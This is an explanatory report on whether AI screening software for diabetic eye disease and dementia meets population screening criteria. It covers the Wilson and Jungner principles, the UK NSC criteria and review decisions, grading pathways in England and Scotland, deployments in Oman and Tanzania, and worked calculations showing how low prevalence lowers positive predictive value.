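# Do AI screening tools for eye disease and dementia meet population screening criteria?

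## What must a screening programme show before it is offered to everyone?

Screening means offering a test to people with no recognised symptoms of a disease, to find those who should have further tests. Examples include mammograms for breast cancer and the heel-prick blood test for newborn babies. Because these programmes reach many healthy people, governments usually check a proposal against a list of requirements, called screening criteria, before they fund it. Most of these lists derive from a 1968 World Health Organization report. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) keeps the British list and advises the UK's governments on which programmes to start, change or stop.

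Companies and researchers now offer screening programmes software that uses artificial intelligence (AI). Some of it sorts photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, by signs of disease. Other tools test memory and thinking, or use speech, scans or medical records to estimate whether a person may have dementia. The NHS already invites people with diabetes to regular eye screening, and specialists accept that this programme does good, but nobody has shown that a screening programme for dementia helps the people who take part.

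### Diabetic retinopathy and dementia

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Years of high blood sugar weaken the small vessels that feed the retina, so they leak, bulge or close. In advanced disease, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed or pull the retina away from the back of the eye. Fluid may also collect in the macula, the central part of the retina that people use for reading and recognising faces. A person can reach a dangerous stage without noticing anything wrong, but a photograph of the retina would show the damage. Timely laser treatment or eye injections can prevent much of the sight loss. Referable diabetic retinopathy is damage serious enough to need closer monitoring or a specialist.

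Dementia is a decline in memory, thinking or behaviour severe enough to disrupt daily life. Several diseases cause it, most often Alzheimer's, and it usually worsens over years. Clinicians take a history, often with a relative's help, test the patient's thinking, look for other explanations such as depression or a thyroid problem, and commonly order a brain scan, because no single test is enough for a diagnosis. Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline that does not yet disrupt daily life, and it may progress, stay stable or reverse. Some drugs ease the symptoms of dementia for a time and some newer ones modestly slow early Alzheimer's, but none cures dementia.

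### Screening, diagnosis and case-finding

J. M. G. Wilson, a medical officer at the Ministry of Health in London, and Gunner Jungner, a clinical chemist in Gothenburg, wrote the 1968 report, *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*. They adopted an American definition from 1951, on which a screening test separates apparently well people who probably have a disease from those who probably do not. A positive result is a reason to see a doctor, who may or may not then diagnose the disease. A diagnostic test establishes whether disease is present so that doctors can decide on treatment. HealthKnowledge's *Differences between screening and diagnostic tests and case finding* reserves diagnostic tests for people with symptoms or a positive screening result. Wilson and Jungner noted that their definition of screening also covers people who have symptoms but have not recognised them. Many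 people with early dementia fit this description because they put their forgetfulness down to age.

Case-finding lies between screening and diagnosis. A GP who offers a memory test to older patients when they come in about something else is case-finding, because the GP chooses whom to test from people already in contact with the service instead of inviting the whole population. (Wilson and Jungner's principles use the word more broadly, for any screening that aims to bring patients to treatment.) An organised programme works from electronic lists, invites and recalls everyone eligible, and checks quality at each step from invitation to treatment, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Explaining targeted screening* (2026). Population screening selects people by age or sex, while targeted screening selects them by risk. Diabetic eye screening fits the targeted definition fairly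 well, since everyone it invites already has diabetes, though the NHS has long run it among its population programmes.

A patient who goes to the doctor with blurred vision has a reason to worry, which makes a positive test more likely to be right, and can ask the doctor whether the test is worth having. People invited to screening, who get a leaflet instead of a conversation, have neither advantage, as the committee pointed out in *Why screening is not the answer to inconsistently applied clinical guidance* (2026).

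Most people who accept a screening invitation would never have developed the disease, so the test cannot benefit them. They may lose only an afternoon, but a few are harmed considerably. The UK National Screening Committee's *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026) treats false positives, anxiety, unnecessary follow-up and overdiagnosis (the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person) as inherent in screening, and therefore sets a higher standard of evidence than many other kinds of health care must meet.

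### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

Two figures describe how well a test sorts people. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and 100 of them have the disease:

| | Have the disease | Do not have the disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
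| Test positive | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Test negative | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 90%. It clears 720 of the 900 people without it, a specificity of 80%, and wrongly flags the other 180. So 90 of the 270 positive results are correct, a positive predictive value of one third.

To fill in the table, researchers need a way to determine who has the disease. The assessment they treat as correct is the reference standard. For retinal photographs this is often the final grade from trained human graders, and for dementia it should be a full clinical diagnosis. Wilson and Jungner specified that the whole population must undergo the definitive examination, including everyone with a negative result. If researchers fully assess only the people who test positive, they cannot tell how many cases the test missed, so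 they cannot calculate its sensitivity. The reference standard can also be wrong. When a grader overlooks a small haemorrhage that the software has detected, the study records the software's correct finding as a false positive.

Most tests give a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off for a positive result. Wilson and Jungner illustrated the effect of this choice with a group of 100 people, 20 of whom were anaemic. With the cut-off at 12 grams of haemoglobin per 100 millilitres of blood, the test found 19 of the 20 but also flagged 10 healthy people. At 10 grams, it flagged only 2 healthy people but missed 5 anaemic ones. Developers of AI software make the same trade-off between missed cases and false positives when they set the score at which an image counts as abnormal.

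Deciding who has a disease is harder when it has no clear boundary. Blood pressure and blood sugar vary continuously across a population, so the line between well and ill is partly a convention. Wilson and Jungner thought a reasonable way to place it was to randomise people to treatment and see who benefits. Memory and thinking scores also change gradually from ordinary ageing to impairment, which makes the choice of cut-off in dementia as contentious as the accuracy of the test.

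### Wilson and Jungner's ten principles

Three of the ten principles concern the condition. It should be an important health problem, it should have a latent or early stage that doctors can recognise, and doctors should understand how it develops from that stage into declared disease. A rare condition can still be important. Wilson and Jungner's example was phenylketonuria, an extremely rare inherited disorder that does serious harm unless treatment begins very early in life.

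They required that the test be suitable and that people find it acceptable. They allowed a screening test a wider margin of error than a diagnostic test because it had to be quick and easy. They were much more willing to accept false positives than missed cases, whereas today's criteria count false positives among the harms of screening.

There should be an accepted treatment for people with recognised disease and an agreed policy on whom to treat. Wilson and Jungner thought the ability to treat was perhaps the most important principle, and by this they meant that treating disease early should lead to better outcomes than treating it once symptoms appear. Otherwise, early detection only makes people patients for longer. They cited chest X-rays for lung cancer as a warning. In at least one survey, patients whose cancer was found before they reported symptoms lived little longer, if at all,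 than those who went to a doctor because they felt ill. The policy on whom to treat matters because a loose definition of disease can turn a large part of the population into patients. A British survey of the time, using a commonly accepted blood-sugar cut-off, implied that about 13% of people in England and Wales had diabetes, but nobody knew whether treating the borderline cases did any good.

The remaining three principles are about running the programme. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available. The cost, including the diagnosis and treatment of everyone the programme finds, should be in reasonable proportion to spending on medical care as a whole. Screening should continue over time, because a one-off "health week" tends to attract the people at lowest risk and misses disease that begins afterwards. Wilson and Jungner doubted that screening would save money. They thought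 it might save doctors' time at the first step, but expected the total work of diagnosis and treatment to grow.

### The UK NSC's twenty criteria

The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme*, last updated in 2022, has twenty numbered criteria under five headings: the condition (1 to 3), the test (4 to 8), the intervention (9 and 10), the screening programme (11 to 14) and implementation (15 to 20). Nine are most directly relevant to AI tools.

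| No. | What the criterion requires | Counterpart in 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "a simple, safe, precise and validated screening test" | A suitable test |
| 5 | Knowledge of the "distribution of test values in the target population", and an agreed "suitable cut-off level" | None |
| 9 | Evidence that treatment before symptoms "leads to better outcomes for the screened individual" than usual care | An accepted treatment |
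| 11 | "high quality randomised controlled trials" showing the programme to be "effective in reducing mortality or morbidity" | None |
| 12 | Evidence that the complete programme is "clinically, socially and ethically acceptable to health professionals and the public" | A test that people accept |
| 13 | Benefits to individuals that outweigh harms, including overdiagnosis, overtreatment, false positives and false reassurance | None |
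| 14 | An opportunity cost "economically balanced in relation to expenditure on medical care as a whole" | Almost the same wording |
| 17 | "a plan for managing and monitoring the screening programme", plus "an agreed set of quality assurance standards" | None |
| 18 | "Adequate staffing and facilities for testing, diagnosis, treatment and programme management" before the programme starts | Facilities for diagnosis and treatment |

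Criterion 11 is the largest change. In a randomised controlled trial of screening, researchers randomly assign people to be invited for screening or to receive usual care, then compare illness and deaths in the two groups. Wilson and Jungner had argued for randomised trials in the body of their book, mainly trials of early treatment, but did not put them on their list. They also saw that once doctors routinely treat early disease, a trial that withholds treatment from some patients looks unethical and can no longer be done. They thought this had already happened with chronic glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

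Evidence weaker than a trial is easy to misread. In a screening project in Baltimore in the 1950s, only 29% of the people invited came, and they were less likely to need medical care than those who stayed away. A follow-up found that participants with major abnormalities died at more than 18 times the rate of those with negative tests. The screening had identified sick people, but, as Wilson and Jungner remarked, the finding shows only that ill people die sooner than healthy ones. It does not show whether earlier diagnosis helped any of them.

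Criterion 13 concerns the balance of benefit and harm, and criterion 14 concerns opportunity cost, meaning what the health service gives up by spending money and staff on screening. That cost includes diagnosis, treatment, training and quality assurance as well as the test, so a programme can be expensive even if the test is cheap. Other criteria make screening close to a last resort, because health services should first have carried out the cost-effective forms of prevention (criterion 2), brought ordinary care for the condition up to standard (15) and considered other ways of managing it (16). Under criterion 20, planners should expect public pressure for wider eligibility, shorter intervals and more sensitive tests.

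Reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee judge each criterion met, not met or uncertain. In the committee's *UK NSC: evidence review process*, "not met" covers both good evidence that a test or treatment performs badly and too little evidence to judge, so a promising tool fails if nobody has tried it in the right population. The rules are slightly more flexible for targeted programmes, because trials in some high-risk groups may be impractical or unethical, but under the committee's *Evidence review criteria* (2013) trials remain the expected standard wherever they are feasible.

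The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026) describe several kinds of screening that fell short for different reasons. For bladder cancer, the problem was the test. Some biomarkers showed promise, but the evidence was too limited to support testing people without symptoms. Screening for partner violence lacked evidence of better outcomes, since most studies measured only detection and referral, and the only one that measured whether violence decreased found no significant effect.

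Prostate cancer was the contested case, since it kills many men and both a blood test and treatment exist. The committee still declined to recommend screening for all men, judging that it would probably do more harm than good, chiefly by leaving men who never needed treatment incontinent or impotent. It backed testing every two years only for men aged 45 to 61 who carry a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and have a family history of certain cancers. About 900 members of the public answered the consultation, and many argued that the committee had overstated the harms, often because they believed a blood test had helped them. Such accounts deserve a hearing, but they cannot settle the matter, because a man whose cancer was found by a test cannot know whether it would ever have troubled him. Only a comparison between groups can estimate how many of these cancers would never have caused trouble,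 and the committee made that comparison using a model that drew on large trials.

### Revisions, and a complaint about the list

Dozens of people have rewritten Wilson and Jungner's 1968 list of ten screening principles. In 2008 Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues, in *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age*, collected more than 50 versions, with genetic screening in mind. Most overlapped heavily with the original, and the additions reflected wider changes in medicine, such as informed choice, cost-effectiveness and the accountability of decision-makers. Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018), in *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, used stricter rules for what counted as a list and still found 41, containing 367 principles, which they condensed to 12. They then asked 56 screening experts to assess the 12 principles. Only 18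 took part, and 12 of those stayed for the second round, so the fact that none of them found a gap is weak evidence that the list is complete. Three of Wilson and Jungner's ten principles concern running a programme, compared with 46% of all the principles in the review. The 1968 list did not include weighing benefits against harms, the ethics and acceptability of the whole programme, or quality management.

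Critics' more basic complaint is that the ten principles are too vague to decide anything. They don't give a minimum sensitivity for a "suitable" test, a maximum cost for a programme, or a rule for a disease that satisfies eight principles and fails two. Andermann and colleagues quoted the newborn-screening specialist R. J. Pollitt, who was disturbed that countries professing to follow the ten principles had arrived at widely different policies, and who saw "no generally accepted way of using these principles" as objective tools for decisions.

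In fairness to Wilson and Jungner, they offered the list as a guide to planning and said they used the word "principles" for convenience. Any fixed minimum for how common a disease must be would also have ruled out phenylketonuria, one of the clearest cases for screening. As a remedy, Andermann and colleagues proposed a guide that has decision-makers compare screening with ordinary care and write down the evidence and trade-offs, leaving a record that others can challenge. The UK NSC does much of this through its published reviews and consultations. Its criteria contain one absolute bar, criterion 9, which excludes any programme that offers the person screened no prospect of benefit.

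The complaint is still partly valid, because the twenty criteria include no minimum sensitivity or formula for weighing one criterion against another. Two competent committees could read the same evidence and disagree, so no accuracy figure, however high, can show by itself that an AI tool has met the criteria.

### A new test inside an existing programme

Most proposals for AI in diabetic eye screening would change how an existing programme reads its photographs, so they count as programme modifications. The UK National Screening Committee's *What the UK NSC looks for when considering new screening tests* (2026) describes what such a proposal needs. Peer-reviewed evidence must show that the new test would improve on the current one, for example by being more accurate, easier to use, cheaper or more popular with the public. The committee looks for analytical validity (the test reliably detects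 what it claims to measure under laboratory conditions), clinical validity (it identifies people with the condition in the population that the programme invites) and clinical utility (its effect on the whole pathway, including harms and resources). For example, software that flags more photographs than human graders do sends more people to eye clinics, which need enough staff to see them.

A modified programme can rely on the existing programme's evidence of benefit only to the extent that the new test finds the same disease in the same people. If software flags much milder damage than graders do, treating the additional people it identifies needs a separate justification. There is no accepted programme of cognitive testing for the general population, so a new test would need its own evidence to satisfy criteria 9, 11 and 13, including evidence that people whose dementia is found through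 screening fare better than those diagnosed in the usual way.

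## Where is AI used in national eye and cognitive screening, and what does it do there?

Most automated grading systems for retinal photographs, which British documents call ARIAS (automated retinal image analysis systems), return one of three results: disease, no disease or ungradable. Health services differ in who looks at the photograph after the software has graded it. This choice, and whether the service already screened people before buying the software, largely determine how many of the UK NSC's twenty criteria a proposal has to meet afresh.

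### Roles for an AI tool

| Role | What happens | Change to a programme, or a new one? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before human graders | Software clears the photographs that look healthy, and people grade the rest in the usual way | Change to an existing programme |
| Replacement for the first grader | Software does the first read and passes what it flags to the second human grader | Change to an existing programme |
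| Sole reader | Software gives the result on the spot, with no human grade before the patient hears it | A change where screening already exists, otherwise a new programme |
| Opportunistic test | A clinic or a phone app tests people who happen to be using it | Case-finding, or a new programme if a health system offers it to everyone |
| Risk score from health records | Software estimates from past diagnoses, prescriptions and similar data who is likeliest to have a disease | Usually a new targeted programme |

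The UK NSC has concentrated on AI as a filter and as a replacement. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) sets out its approach. Because the software would join a programme already supported by evidence, the committee reassesses only the criteria on accuracy (4 and 5), clinical effect (11), acceptability (12), cost (14), and quality assurance and staffing (17 and 18).

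A sole reader is harder to classify. In a clinic that already photographs people with diabetes and sends the images to a hospital for grading, the software replaces the human graders. This is a modification, but a big one because no person checks the software's grades. In a district with no eye screening, introducing the same software means starting a programme, so the health system also has to find people to invite and doctors to treat them, and all twenty criteria apply.

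Opportunistic testing is case-finding as long as clinicians choose which of their own patients to test. A GP can also use a risk score as a prompt, but a health service that uses one to choose whom to invite has begun targeted screening. The score is then the programme's first test, and the planners have to justify its cut-off as they would for any other screening test.

### How England grades a diabetic eye photograph

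Each local service builds its invitation list from GPs' electronic records (*Diabetic eye screening cohort management*). Under the *NHS Diabetic eye screening pathway standards from 1st October 2024* (2024), the list covers everyone aged 12 or over who has diabetes, other than diabetes that arises in pregnancy, and can perceive light in at least one eye. In 2020–21, during the pandemic, the programme offered screening to 1.49 million people and 67.9% attended, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an evidence review for its latest look at AI.

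At the appointment, staff widen the pupils with eye drops and take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, where the optic nerve meets the eye. Graders then give each eye a retinopathy grade (R) and a maculopathy grade (M).

| Grade | What the grader sees | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| R0, M0 | No retinopathy and a clear macula | Routine recall in one or two years |
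| R1 | Background retinopathy: tiny bulges in the vessels, which may leak a little | Routine recall, if the macula is clear |
| R2 | Pre-proliferative retinopathy: widespread vessel changes and bleeding | Surveillance every three to six months for the low-risk form |
| R3 | Proliferative retinopathy: fragile new vessels | Hospital if active, surveillance if treated and stable |
| M1 | Damage at the macula | Surveillance or hospital, depending on risk |
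| U | A photograph nobody can grade | Examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye |

R2, R3 and M1 together make up referable retinopathy, and the worse eye decides what happens to the patient. The photographs pass through up to four kinds of grader:

1. A primary grader looks at every photograph.
2. Anything marked R3 or U, or showing some other eye disease, goes straight to a referral outcome grader.
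3. A secondary grader, who does not see the first grade, looks at everything marked R1, R2 or M1. The secondary grader also gets a random 10% of the photographs that the primary grader passed as healthy.
4. If the two disagree, an arbitration grader, who can see both grades, decides.
5. The referral outcome grader reviews patients with referable disease and confirms whether they need a hospital appointment.

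Other mature programmes, including Ireland's, also grade in tiers, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*.

### Where the software would go

In 2024 the UK NSC received a proposal to replace the primary grader with software. The secondary grader would then see every photograph the software flagged or could not grade, and a random 10% of those it cleared. The other option is to keep the primary grader and use the software as a filter, so that the grader sees only the flagged and ungradable photographs and a small sample of the rest.

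In 2017 about a third of people with diabetes in the UK had some retinopathy. As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 people come for screening, 340 of them have retinopathy, and the software sorts them perfectly. With a filter, human graders would still need to read the photographs of about 400 people (the 340 plus 10% of the other 660). This would save the primary graders about 600 of their 1,000 reads. A replacement would save all 1,000 and leave the secondary graders with about as much work as they have now.

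Real software also flags some healthy eyes, so the saving would be smaller. If the software filters photographs before primary grading, the extra photographs go to the primary graders, who can overturn the result with little effort. If it replaces the primary graders, they go to the secondary graders, and the service needs enough of those to grade them.

When the software is used as a filter, two people still grade each photograph that shows disease, as they do today, but only one does when the software replaces a grader. In the proposed pathway, as Macdonald and colleagues drew it, a patient returns to routine recall without arbitration if the software flags a photograph and the secondary grader finds no referable disease. At present, that requires either two graders in agreement or an arbitrator. Skipping arbitration is reasonable if the software flags a lot of trivial damage, since arbitrating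 every such case would cancel out the saving, but it puts more weight on one person's judgement.

Either way, in the example about 600 people would go home without anyone having looked at their photographs. Today at least one trained person looks at every photograph. The software's sensitivity, especially for the severe grades, is therefore its most important property. If it grades R1 as R0, the patient probably comes to no harm, but if it grades R3 as R0, the patient may lose sight before the next appointment.

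Macdonald and colleagues also raised the problem of anchoring bias, the tendency to rely on an answer already given. Secondary graders currently work without seeing the first grade. If the new system showed them the software's result, some might go along with it, and their errors would no longer be independent of the software's. Most accuracy studies test the software alone, so they cannot detect this effect.

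England, Wales and Northern Ireland still rely on human graders for diabetic eye screening. In 2021 the UK National Screening Committee considered automated grading as a major programme modification (*Major programme modification*, 2021) and turned it down. In 2026 reviewers judged that some products met the accuracy criteria, but that the criteria on clinical effect and cost were not met. They advised testing the better products inside the live service. The committee invited comments on that conclusion until 3 August (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye screening programme*, 2026). Its next listed meeting was due on 26 November 2026 (*UK NSC meetings and minutes*), and it usually publishes minutes about six weeks after it meets. The 2021 recommendation stands until the committee publishes a new one.

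### Scotland and Portugal

Scotland began its screening programme in 2003 and added an automated grader, iGradingM, in 2011 (WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* gives 2012). Before that, researchers used photographs from Glasgow and Fife to check that the software kept its performance outside the centre where they had developed it. The health service had reason to want it because the number of people with diabetes was growing by 3–5% a year.

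The software checks whether each patient's photographs are gradable and free of retinopathy. If they are, no human needs to grade them. If they show any retinopathy, or are too poor to judge, they go to a level 1 human grader. That grader passes images confirmed as abnormal or ungradable to level 2, which sends anything worse than mild retinopathy, or any maculopathy, to level 3. The UK National Screening Committee's review lists this as automated primary grading, but all three levels of human grader still follow the software, so it is a filter in the terms used above.

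iGradingM belongs to an older generation of software. Macdonald and colleagues call it rules-based, whereas the 2026 review calls it machine learning. There may be less disagreement here than it seems, since software of that period commonly measured features its designers had chosen, such as microaneurysms (the tiny bulges of early retinopathy), and then used a trained classifier to sort the results. Newer systems learn from graded photographs which features matter. They generally perform better, but it is harder to explain why they flagged a particular eye, and manufacturers update them often.

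Scotland's long experience is the best evidence that a national programme can use software to grade images first, but it applies only partly to England. Scottish staff take one photograph of each eye instead of England's two, and use drops only when small pupils spoil the picture. Scotland also has a single national computer system that can generate appointments and referrals as well as store the images (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015, *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme*). England has no national system and two software suppliers, so its IT staff would have to connect any AI product to both.

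Scotland has also done this without a UK NSC recommendation in favour, which is possible because the committee only advises.

The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers found software already doing the primary grading in two countries, Scotland and Portugal. Its use is probably narrower in Portugal. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, in the trade magazine Retinal Physician, counted Scotland as the only early adopter and found no widespread use of automated grading in other national or regional programmes.

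### National programmes, trials and products on sale

Oman's health ministry launched a national project that uses AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy. By August 2026, it had screened more than 43,000 people at 25 health institutions (Subash, 2026, *Oman turns to AI to tackle diabetes-related blindness*). The software selected more than 12,000 of them, a little under 30%, for examination by a specialist. The ministry eventually wants to screen every adult registered with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. About 15% of adults in Oman have diabetes.

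The ministry also reported that the wait for a specialist appointment fell from 62 days to eight in the first seven months, an 87% cut that the newspaper described as shorter waiting lists. A shorter wait is plausible, because a screening visit now takes about 15 minutes instead of an hour and a half, which leaves ophthalmologists more time for difficult cases. But this is the ministry's own before-and-after comparison, and Subash did not say how many of the 12,000 had referable disease. Without that figure, it is impossible to tell whether the software is finding patients who need care or sending many healthy people to clinics. The project is meant to be national, as its name suggests, and the 25 sites are its first phase.

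In Tanzania the software is the sole reader of patients' eye photographs. Patients there usually wait days or weeks for a hospital doctor to look at their photographs, and many never come back. In a randomised trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, half the patients got the software's result and talked with a health worker before they left. The Ministry of Health, which collaborated on the trial, has since committed to using AI in several regions, according to *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, a page from the International Centre for Eye Health in London.

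The patients in the Tanzanian trial were already attending eye screening, so the trial tested a change to an existing service. Very few African countries have such a service. The result will be of limited help to a health ministry that has cameras and software but no clinic within reach that can give laser treatment.

The United States has no national list for inviting everyone with diabetes to eye screening. Clinics and health systems buy cleared AI products and use them on their own patients, which is closer to case-finding than to an organised programme. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers found four before-and-after studies of such use, from the United States and Spain, none of which took place inside an organised national or regional programme. American interest is largely in reaching people who now miss out. At the American Academy of Ophthalmology's meeting in October 2026,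 Grayson Armstrong of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, presented case studies of AI as a means to health equity (Bonavitacola, 2026, *AAO 2026*). Software in a clinic can grade only the eyes of patients who come in, so someone still has to contact those who don't. Retinal Physician's article cautions, rightly it seems, that lasting falls in blindness have depended on organising a central programme as well as on getting the photographs taken.

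Hospitals in India also use AI to detect eye disease, and doctors there described it as a tool and not a replacement for them, according to CNA's *India turns to AI to improve healthcare access* (2026). This is again software in hospitals, not a national programme that invites people for screening. Singapore does have such a programme, and *Teleophthalmology and retina* ranks its national retinopathy service as the second largest after the UK's. Adding an AI grader there would be the same kind of modification as England's, made to a programme that already has a steady supply of photographs and a route to treatment.

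### Cognitive testing

The UK has no dementia screening programme in which an AI tool could be used. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) reconsidered population screening for dementia on 27 November 2025 and recommended against it (*UK NSC draft minutes November 2025*, 2026). Its staff had found a good deal of research published since the last review in 2019, but most of the screening tools were still questionnaires, and the tools lacked clinical utility for population screening.

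The roles in the table above look different for cognition because there are no graders to assist and no first read to take over. Some of the available tools are risk scores. The others are sole readers or opportunistic tests, such as Singapore's PENSIEVE-AI, which assesses people from their drawings. Offering any of them to everyone over a certain age would start a new screening programme, which would have to meet all twenty criteria, but a GP who uses one on a patient worried about memory is using it for diagnosis.

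Risk scores have the clearest route into national dementia screening. Some respondents to the committee's consultation asked for screening of high-risk groups instead of everyone, and the committee encouraged proposals for targeted screening through its open call for topics. Software that calculates risk scores from GP records could identify such a group. The service would still need a second test for the people identified, enough memory clinics to assess them, and evidence that they benefited from learning the results.

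A national memory check announced by another government may not use AI, because a health service can run one with a short questionnaire. For the screening criteria, it matters whether software decides the result and whether the service invites a whole age group or tests patients who come to a clinic.

### Why a CE mark or FDA clearance is not a recommendation to screen

Companies need a regulator's permission, or its equivalent, before they can sell diagnostic software. In the European Union this is the CE mark, which means the device meets the legal requirements on safety and performance for the manufacturer's stated purpose. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides. Both processes assess a product, whereas a screening committee has to judge the whole programme in which the product would be used.

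A CE mark allows a system to be sold, but does not guarantee that it detects disease as well as human graders. *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms for the detection of diabetic eye disease* (2025), in the Association of Optometrists' magazine OT, reports that researchers invited 25 companies with CE-marked systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy to take part in a test and evaluated eight systems on photographs from the North East London screening programme. According to the UK National Screening Committee, only three of the eight matched the human graders' sensitivity for referable disease. A hospital that relied on the CE mark alone could have bought any of the eight.

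Clearance also does not establish how well a product performs in a particular place. The 2026 reviewers found that results varied with the manufacturer and the setting, and some systems may perform differently by age or ethnic group. An update can also change the software after a study has finished.

In 2025 a group of stakeholders agreed a target product profile, a list of what AI must do to be considered for England's diabetic eye screening programme. The requirements include compliance with medical-device law, sensitivity for sight-threatening disease at least as good as the current state of the art, clinical outcomes no worse than under the existing pathway, adequate accuracy across age, gender, ethnicity and type of diabetes, and evidence that the software is worth its cost.

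## How many positive results are wrong when the disease is uncommon?

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, one in ten had the disease and only a third of the positive results were correct. If four in ten had it, three-quarters of the same test's positive results would be correct, as Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*. The share rises because there are fewer healthy people for the test to flag by mistake. Far fewer than one in ten people over 65 have undiagnosed dementia, so most positive results from a fairly good test would be wrong.

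### The formula

Prevalence is the share of a group who have the disease when the test takes place. Call it *p*, and write sensitivity as *Se* and specificity as *Sp*, all as fractions of 1. People with the disease make up *p* of the group and the test flags *Se* of them, so correct positives are *p* × *Se* of the whole group. People without it make up 1 − *p*, and the test wrongly flags 1 − *Sp* of them. The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore:

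$$PPV = \frac{p \times Se}{p \times Se + (1 - p)(1 - Sp)}$$

The role of specificity is clearer when the formula is written in odds. The odds of disease after a positive result are the odds before it multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines this ratio as *Se* / (1 − *Sp*). At 2.5% prevalence, the odds before testing are 1 to 39, so a test needs a likelihood ratio of 39 before a positive result is as likely to be right as wrong. With 85% sensitivity, that requires a specificity of 97.8%.

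### 100,000 people over 65

Suppose a health service tests 100,000 people over 65, and 2.5% of them have undiagnosed dementia. The test has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. It finds 2,125 of the 2,500 people with dementia and misses 375. It also flags 15% of the 97,500 people without dementia, which is 14,625 people. Of the 16,750 people who test positive, 2,125 have dementia, a positive predictive value of 12.7%, or about one in eight. Memory clinics would have to assess all 16,750 to identify the people with dementia.

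A negative result is much more reliable, since only 375 of the 83,250 people who test negative have dementia. But 97.5% of the whole group don't have dementia, so a negative result only raises a person's chance of not having it from 97.5% to 99.5%.

The 2.5% is an assumption, but official figures suggest it is about right. In 2024, 4.2% of people aged 65 and over on GP lists in England had a dementia diagnosis, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Dementia profile* (2025). NHS England's *Primary Care Dementia Data, June 2026* (2026) estimates that 66.2% of people with dementia in this age group have been diagnosed. Together, these figures imply that about 6.3% of the age group have dementia and about 2.1% have it undiagnosed. In Wales, the diagnosis rate fell from 57.2% to 55.2% in a year, according to Nation.Cymru's *Dementia diagnosis rate falls in Wales as more than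 20,000 people* (2026). If dementia is as common there as in England, about 2.8% of older people in Wales have it undiagnosed.

The weak point is the estimated total, which is based on the Cognitive Function and Ageing Study. The study's second round ended in 2011, and the King's Fund, a health think tank, has pointed out that the estimate adjusts for age and sex but not for ethnicity or deprivation. NHS England has also revised its estimate before, from 7.1% of people aged 65 and over to 6.5%, according to Pulse's *How many people are currently thought to have dementia?* Still, if between 2% and 3% of people have undiagnosed dementia, this test's predictive value is between about 10% and 15%.

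The assumed accuracy is also realistic. The UK National Screening Committee's *Population screening for dementia in adults* (2025), a survey of recent research, cites an American review of studies of the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a widely used paper test. The review's pooled sensitivity and specificity were both 89%. With those figures, the predictive value in the cohort would be 17%.

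### What improves the predictive value

The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Version | Cases found | Cases missed | False positives | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 2.5% prevalence | 2,125 | 375 | 14,625 | 13% |
| Sensitivity raised to 95% | 2,375 | 125 | 14,625 | 14% |
| Specificity raised to 95% | 2,125 | 375 | 4,875 | 30% |
| Original test, 12% prevalence | 10,200 | 1,800 | 13,200 | 44% |

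Raising sensitivity finds 250 more people with dementia, which may matter a great deal to them, but it barely changes the predictive value. Even a test that missed nobody would have a predictive value of only 15%. In this cohort, each percentage point of sensitivity adds 25 correct positives, while each point of specificity removes 975 false ones. When a disease is uncommon, how far people can trust a positive result therefore depends mostly on specificity.

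Even a test with very high specificity may produce mostly false positives if the disease is rare enough. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* describes a quick test for mild cognitive impairment with 95% specificity and 80% sensitivity. If the whole population were screened, about 86% of positive results would be wrong, based on the paper's prevalence estimate of just over 1%.

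The other way to improve the predictive value is to test a group in which more people have the disease. For example, a risk score drawn from GP records might pick out a group with 12% prevalence. Some people with dementia would fall outside that group, though, and the 1,800 missed cases in the table don't include them. *Is Dementia Screening of Apparently Healthy Individuals Justified?* (Chambers, Sivananthan and Brayne, 2017) calculates the predictive value of a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in three settings. It is 97% in a locked long-term care unit where 80% of residents have dementia, 77% in a memory clinic where 30% of patients do, and 34% in the general population, where 6% do. The 6% includes people who already have a diagnosis, whom a screening programme would have no reason to test. At 2.5% prevalence, 17% of the test's positive results would be correct.

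Positive results are much more likely to be correct in diabetic eye screening because the disease is more common. About a third of people with diabetes in the UK have some retinopathy, so if a test had 85% sensitivity and specificity for any retinopathy, about three-quarters of the people it flagged would have it. Retinopathy serious enough to refer is less common, so the predictive value for it would be lower.

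Measured results follow the same pattern, though less closely. *How to choose the most appropriate cognitive test to evaluate cognitive complaints* compares two studies of the Abbreviated Mental Test, a short set of questions. The positive predictive value was 71% in the study where 29% of participants had dementia and 43% in the one where about 4% did. The second study had only about a dozen people with dementia, so its confidence interval is wide, from 25% to 63%.

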